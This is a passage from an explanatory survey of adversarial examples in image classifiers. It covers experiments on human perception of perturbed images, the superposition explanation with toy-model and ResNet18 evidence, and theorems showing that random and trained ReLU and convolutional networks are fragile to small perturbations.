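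The 38 participants saw an image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut short any further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". Such brief exposure makes people err even on ordinary images, so small effects become measurable. It also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lack. There were four kinds of image:

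- ordinary photographs
- photographs with a perturbation towards the other class, of up to 32 steps on the 0–255 scale
- photographs with the same perturbation upside down
- photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation of up to 40 steps towards one of the two classes

The upside-down perturbations hide as much of the image as the upright ones, so they control for damage to it. They changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. When the image shows an aeroplane, both buttons are wrong, so any preference for the attacked class must come from the perturbation. Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices.

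These perturbations were large enough to see, though people with unlimited time still recognised the objects. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used much smaller ones. Goodfellow again contributed, as did Jonathon Shlens, one of his two co-authors on the 2014 paper. In its summary, Google DeepMind (2024) said that the perturbations systematically influenced human judgement under controlled conditions. In a talk on this work, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein showed an example with ε = 2 on the 0–255 scale and explained that the bias in human judgement grows with the size of the perturbation.

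People's bias in forced choices is a much smaller effect than a network's confident errors. But it weakens Goodfellow's early argument that people do not share the networks' errors at all, and it fits the idea that some of the patterns are in the images rather than in the networks.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition offers another explanation for why weights respond to the wrong things. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks. In this field, a "feature" is usually a direction in the space of a layer's activations. For example, a layer represents fur by moving its activations in the direction for fur. A layer with two units can have only two perpendicular directions. But if features are sparse (each is absent from most images), the layer can represent more than two by using directions that aren't perpendicular.

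Take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network computes its output for each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction, then applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The first feature has changed the dot products for the other two, but the ReLU sets these negative values to 0, so the output is correct.

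If an attacker adds 0.3 of the second feature and 0.3 of the third, the activations become (0.7, 0), and the dot products are 0.7, −0.35 and −0.35. After the ReLU, the first feature is 30% weaker, and the two that the attacker added are zero. If the features had perpendicular directions in three dimensions, the first would have stayed at 1.

With more features, the effects add up as they do with pixels. If 100 features each overlap with a target by 0.1, and the attacker pushes each by 0.02 with the right sign, the target moves by 100 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2. Random pushes of the same size would typically move it by 0.02. This is the dot-product argument again, with the overlaps as the weights. The features need no useful connection to the target, because the overlap is enough to move it.

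### Evidence from toy models and ResNet18

Elhage and colleagues linked superposition to adversarial examples in 2022, using small models in which they knew every feature. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, both at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this work. Their toy model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstructs them with a ReLU layer:

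h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

They measure superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. (The paper's formula divides by n, which it also uses for the number of features, but only dividing by the number of hidden units gives features per dimension.) The three features above share two hidden units, which gives 3/2 = 1.5, and any value over 1 requires features to overlap.

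They offer four lines of evidence, one theoretical and three experimental. The theoretical one is that superposition could account for six known facts about adversarial examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they push many unrelated features that happen to overlap with the target. This is only weak support, since several rival theories can explain the same facts.

| Model | What the researchers changed | What happened |
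|---|---|---|
| Toy model | How often features are present | As features became rarer, superposition and vulnerability rose together |
| Toy model | Adversarial training | Superposition and vulnerability fell |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | Strength of adversarial training | An indirect measure of superposition fell |

They first trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared, from 100% of inputs down to 10%. They attacked each model with perturbations a tenth as long as a typical input. When they repeated the earlier team's version, with attacks computed from the known weights, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability rose with superposition except when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions, which made it drop, so the pattern of overlap matters as well as its amount.

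The experiment varies how often features occur, but this also changes the test data, so it does not isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in test data should have made models with more superposition look more robust, and so cannot explain the trend.

Adversarial training avoids the problem because it does not change the distribution of features. It reduced superposition at a given sparsity, and among the models compared, the ordinary ones had about twice as much average overlap between features as the robust ones. The robust models were often less vulnerable to attack than their level of superposition would predict. There is therefore causal evidence in both directions in toy models.

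Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. More superposition should make the activations harder to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on four ResNet18s, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 and 5. For the same number of active entries, the autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks.

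Adversarial training caused the errors to fall here, but the reason is uncertain. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but one possibility is that robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not features overlap. A network that had dropped its non-robust features might behave this way, so Ilyas's account could predict the same result. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not test whether it makes a real network vulnerable.

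They also counted how many dictionary entries were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, the average was 126 for clean images, 128 under FGSM and 351 under PGD. In the three stages before it, PGD raised the count by 23% to 39%. An attack on many overlapping features should activate more entries, as PGD did, but this evidence is correlational. An autoencoder trained on ordinary activations might need more entries for any unusual input, and they did not compare the attacks with random noise of the same size.

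The 2014 argument takes a network's weights as given, while non-robust features and superposition offer different explanations for them. On Ilyas's account, a network responds to a faint pattern because the pattern predicts the class. On the superposition account, the network may respond because it had to store something else in the same dimensions, whether or not the pattern predicts the class. Gorton and Lewis reconcile the superposition account with the experiment on wrong labels by proposing that perturbations change combinations of useful features, from which a second network can learn.

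Transfer is harder to explain with superposition. Two networks would have to let the same features overlap, though each could arrange them in many different ways. Nakkiran's examples, which fool one network and no other, fit better with each network having its own arrangement. If superposition turns out to be a main cause of adversarial examples, a network of a given size will have to store fewer features to be robust, even with better data.

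## Theorems about ReLU networks, from 2020

An experiment can show only that one gradient step fools the particular networks tested. From 2020, several groups proved that one step must fool large families of networks. They began with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training, and later covered small trained networks.

The theorems concern networks with a single output, the score, whose sign gives the label. The entries of an image have a typical size of 1, so an image with n entries has a length (L2 norm) of about √n. An attack succeeds if a change much shorter than the image flips the sign. "Gradient" here means the gradient of the score with respect to the image. With two classes, it lies along the same line as the gradient of the loss.

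### Random weights

A linear classifier whose weight vector has length 1 and points in a random direction gives a typical image a score of about 1 in size, however large n is, because most of the n terms cancel. Moving the image a distance of 1 along the weight vector changes the score by 1, which is about enough to flip its sign. An ImageNet photograph with 150,528 entries has a length of 388, so this move is about 0.26% of the image's length.

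Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that many random ReLU networks are about this fragile. Their theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For any given image x and almost any choice of random weights, an attacker who follows the gradient in many tiny steps flips the sign of the network's output within a distance of about ‖x‖/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

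The theorem makes no assumption about how images are distributed, whereas the results based on concentration of measure do, and those results apply to every classifier of such data. Daniely and Schacham consider it a weakness that they cover every classifier, because people classify images without being fooled. They think the cases worth explaining are those in which a robust classifier exists but the network is not robust.

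They also tried the attack on networks of two to eight layers trained to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Each digit was a vector of length 28, and for most digits gradient descent found a misclassified input within a few units of the original. The theorem does not cover these networks, but the distances are about the size it predicts.

### One step on a two-layer network

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, replaced the many tiny steps with one. Their network has k hidden units and computes

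f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + a₂ψ(w₂·x) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x)) / √k

where ψ is the activation function, each wᵢ is a random vector of length about 1, and each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. The proof rests on three facts:

1. The score has a constant size. Each unit's input wᵢ·x is typically about 1. The outputs have random signs, so their sum grows only as √k, and the division by √k cancels this. With ReLUs the typical score is 0.7, whatever n and k are.
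2. The gradient has a constant length. It is a sum of the weight vectors of the active units, again with random signs and divided by √k. With ReLUs its length is also about 0.7.
3. The gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than √n.

If the gradient were constant, the distance to the boundary would be the score divided by the gradient's length, or about 0.7/0.7 = 1. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lemma that allows for some change. If the gradient varies by at most 15% of its length along the way, a step that would shift the score by 1 under a constant gradient shifts it by between 0.85 and 1.15, so the attacker needs at most a slightly longer step.

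The third fact is the hardest to prove. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes only when units switch on or off. A step of length 1 changes a unit's input by about 1/√n, so only units whose inputs are within about that distance of zero can switch. The table gives rough figures for a very wide network and a step of length 1 in a random direction.

| | n = 784 (MNIST) | n = 150,528 (ImageNet) |
|---|---|---|
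| Length of the image | 28 | 388 |
| Step as a share of that length | 3.6% | 0.26% |
| Units that switch | 1.1% | 0.08% |
| Change in the gradient, relative to its length | 15% | 4% |

So the larger the image, the more nearly linear the network is over the distance that matters.

An attacker chooses the direction after seeing the weights, so the proof has to limit the gradient's change in every direction at once, which is why it needs conditions on width. For smooth activations, the number of hidden units must grow more slowly than exponentially in n. For ReLUs, the limit is stricter, and there must also be somewhat more hidden units than image entries. Daniely and Schacham's theorem applies only when there are far fewer units than entries, so a small gap remained where the two numbers are about equal.

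Bubeck and colleagues call their theorems a theoretical confirmation of the linearity hypothesis. They prove them with the dot-product argument of 2014, using the gradient in place of the weights and bounding the error this causes. The theorems use the L2 norm, so the step follows the gradient rather than its sign.

FGSM would work on these networks too. The entries of a random gradient roughly follow a bell curve, so FGSM needs an ε of about 1.25/√n to shift the score as far as a gradient step of length 1. For an image the size of an ImageNet photograph, that is about 0.3% of a typical input entry. The FGSM perturbation has a length of about 1.25, which is well within the region where the gradient hardly changes.

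However, random weights are the most favourable case for the 2014 argument. They match the image only by chance, so Tanay and Griffin's objection that the clean score also grows with image size does not apply. The theorems do not cover trained networks. Training aligns the weights with the images, which raises the scores and can move the boundary farther from the images.

### More layers and wider networks

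In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the one-step result to ReLU networks with any fixed number of layers. The layers may differ in width, as long as none is exponentially wider than another. The result also closes the gap that the two-layer theorems left. The proof again shows that the gradient is large enough and hardly changes near the image. ReLU gradients jump where units switch on or off, but the total effect of these jumps is small when the layers are wide.

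The theorem describes what happens as networks become extremely large. The proof assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the width of the widest layer and C is a constant. Even with one hidden layer, C = 1 and log D = 7, this is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. No real network meets this requirement, though the true requirement is probably far lower.

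The distance within which an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the guarantee weakens as layers are added. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of n, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant score, so that small changes have no effect and there are no adversarial examples.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width in earlier theorems, which ruled out the possibility that exponentially wide networks are safer. Their two-layer theorem also allows almost any continuous activation function whose slope grows no faster than a power of its input.

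Montanari and Wu managed this by showing that the network is nearly linear only along the gradient, the one direction the attack uses, whereas earlier proofs showed it in every direction around the image. The proof is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the score. But the gradient depends on the first layer's response to x only through the unit inputs wᵢ·x. Once those inputs are known, the part of each weight vector perpendicular to x is still random, so the proof can treat it as freshly drawn.

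### Convolutional networks

The theorems above are for fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers convolutional networks with a different kind of proof.

The proof considers all the images made from x by rotating the vector of values at every position in the same way. Because the first layer is random, the score has the same probability distribution for each of these copies. Suppose the activation function is odd, meaning ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), as some S-shaped functions are. Reversing the sign of the input then reverses the sign of the score, so half of the copies get each label. By concentration of measure, almost every copy is close to one with the opposite label, so x very probably is too.

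The first theorem applies to networks whose activations are odd functions. After the first layer, such a network can have any width and depth and can curve arbitrarily sharply, so adversarial examples can exist without local linearity. A second theorem covers ReLUs, but only for a fixed number of layers.

The proof gives no way to find the adversarial examples. Montanari and Wu had made the same point about isoperimetric arguments in general. Such arguments explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why FGSM finds them so easily, which was the main evidence for linearity in 2014.

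In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel used the linear argument in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* to prove that one gradient step flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 95%. The step is about √n times shorter than a typical image, essentially the shortest possible. They again show that the gradient hardly changes nearby, this time by using a Fourier transform to bound how much each layer can stretch a change, as Szegedy and colleagues had for AlexNet. The theorem requires a smooth activation and a fixed number of layers, with widths that do not grow much from one layer to the next. They conjecture that it also holds for ReLUs.

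The 2025 theorem for ReLUs and the 2026 theorem both require many values at each position of the image. The number of values must exceed the logarithm of the image size, by a growing factor in the 2025 theorem and by a fixed factor in the 2026 theorem. A colour photograph has only three values at each position, so we can conclude little about ordinary photographs from either theorem.

### Why training can choose a fragile network

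When a network has more weights than it needs, many different settings classify every training image correctly. Gradient descent tends to find particular ones, a tendency called its implicit bias. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, had worked out where it leads for a class of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss. Once the network fits every training image, further training in very small steps turns the weights towards a solution of

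minimise the sum of all squared weights and biases, subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training image x with label y = ±1

Strictly, the weights approach a point that meets the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the true minimum.

For a linear classifier without a bias, this helps robustness, because the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training image. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that it can have the opposite effect in two-layer networks.

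A small example, close to one in their paper, shows why. Take 3,000 training images of 10,000 pixels each. Every image has one pixel at 100 and the rest at 0, and no two images share a bright pixel. Half have the label +1 and half −1. Three networks give every image a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

- The guarded network has one unit per image, with a weight of 0.02 on that image's bright pixel and a bias of −1.
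- The unguarded network also has one unit per image, but with a weight of 0.01 and no bias.
- The merged network has only two units, one per label. Each has a weight of 0.01 on the bright pixels of all the images with its label, and no bias.

Suppose we take an image labelled +1 and add 0.07 to every pixel that is bright in any of the 1,500 images labelled −1. In the guarded network, this raises the inputs of the units for those images from −1 to only −0.9986, so the units stay off and the score stays at 1. In the unguarded network, the inputs were exactly 0, so any increase switches the units on. The score falls by 1,500 × 0.01 × 0.07 = 1.05, from 1 to −0.05, and the label flips. The merged network adds up the same contributions in one unit and fails in the same way.

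| | Guarded | Unguarded | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a perturbation that flips the label | at least 50 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 6,000 | 60 | 1.5 |

(The sums assume that each unit divides its weight between the two layers in the cheapest way, which doesn't affect its output.)

The biases that protect the guarded network add a lot to the total size of its weights, so a preference for small weights counts against it. The merged network has by far the smallest total, and on these images it behaves just like a linear classifier. Training doesn't end exactly at any of the three networks, but the example shows that a preference for small weights favors networks like the merged one.

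Vardi and colleagues proved this for training images of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A two-layer ReLU network with at least one unit per image can fit these images so that changing any label requires a perturbation proportional to √n. But if each label has a fixed share of the N training images, every network that meets the first-order conditions fails under a perturbation proportional to √(n/N). This holds for any number of hidden units and any starting weights.

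The perturbation is a multiple of the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. The attacker subtracts it from images labelled +1 and adds it to images labelled −1, which flips the network's classification of all of them. The perturbation depends only on the training set, so it also fools every other two-layer network that training on the same images could produce. In this setting, universal perturbations and transfer can be proved, and both come from the network's sensitivity to all the training images at once.

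The main restriction is on the number of images. If each image has n entries, there can be about n/3 images when they are exactly perpendicular, but only about √n when they point in random directions. Vardi and colleagues went well beyond this in experiments with random points, using up to n^1.5 of them. A single perturbation much shorter than √n still flipped the classification of every point whose score was within 10% of the smallest, which was at least 92% of the points. However, they had trained the networks to a loss below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary practice.

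### Accurate on new images and still fragile

Vardi's theorem concerns the training images. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to new images. The paper assumes that the data form K round clusters with nearly perpendicular centres of length √n, and that every point in a cluster has the same label. The training set must have somewhat more than K examples, and can be much larger than n.

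They proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained to the same limit classifies almost all new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. But adding up the cluster centres, with their labels as signs, gives the direction of a perturbation that flips the network's labels for almost all of those examples. Its length is proportional to √(n/K), so when the number of clusters K is about √n, the length grows only as the fourth root of n. A robust network with one unit per cluster also exists here, and flipping one of its labels takes a perturbation longer than √n/8.

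Frei and colleagues compare the trained network with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the signed centres. This classifier responds to all K centres, and so does the trained network, although it is not linear. The robust network responds only to the cluster that an example belongs to. When the clusters are tight, even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is both accurate and robust, so accuracy on these data does not require giving up robustness.

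The sum of the signed centres is a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. This result differs from their account in that the robust network is accurate without that feature. Training still produces the fragile network because it has smaller weights.

The conditions are strict at realistic sizes. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry and p is the largest dot product between two centres, the theorem requires

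K(p + 4σ√n·ln n + 1) ≤ (n − 4σ√n·ln n + 1)/10

For n = 150,528 and σ = 1, this does not allow even one cluster. It allows about 300 perpendicular clusters if σ = 1/388, but then the points in each cluster are almost identical. Photographs in a real class vary much more than that.

### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found another way training can leave a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a pixel is 0 in every training image, like those in the corners of most MNIST digits, training never changes the first-layer weights on it, because the gradient for each weight is a multiple of the pixel's value. These weights keep their random starting values, so an attacker can move the network's score by altering the pixel, even though it has never had anything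 to do with the label.

The same is true of any direction in which the training images do not vary at all. If the images lie in a flat subspace, the part of the gradient perpendicular to it has a length of at least

√(share of hidden units that are active × share of directions that are unused / 2)

with high probability. If both shares are a half, that is 0.35, about half the length of the gradient in a random ReLU network. Training almost stops once the scores are moderately large, so a perturbation that is short compared with the image should be enough to flip the smallest ones. This agrees with what the dimpled manifold model describes, and with the suggestion that networks stay fragile because of what remains of their initial weights.

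Melamed and colleagues also proved that such perturbations exist, but their proof requires the unused directions to far outnumber the hidden units. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 entries, this condition allows at most eight hidden units. Photographs also don't lie exactly in a subspace. On CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, but the images still vary a little in the others, so training changes the weights along those directions too.

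The mechanism points to two remedies. One is to start training from smaller random weights, and the other is weight decay, which shrinks the unused weights because training on the images does not restore them. Both made the networks more robust to perturbations perpendicular to the data, and experiments suggested this may also hold for deeper networks. Neither addresses the fragility that Vardi's group found, because in the limit they studied, the weights are combinations of the training images and what remains of the initial random weights no longer matters.

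### From two layers to practical networks

The theorems on trained networks cover only networks with two fully connected layers and two classes. Vardi's and Frei's also assume that training takes infinitely small steps and never stops, and Melamed's assumes that only the first layer is trained. Practical networks have many layers, often convolutional ones, and are trained for a limited time. The theorems therefore prove that training can cause fragility in this way, but not that it does so in a photograph classifier.

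The theorems support a 2014 suggestion by Goodfellow and colleagues, who suspected that ordinary training, rather than the units themselves, makes ReLU networks fragile. Their reason was that a ReLU network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image. In Vardi's and Frei's settings, this suspicion is provably right. The robust solution and the fragile one can have the same layout and number of units, and adding more units does not make training produce the robust one.
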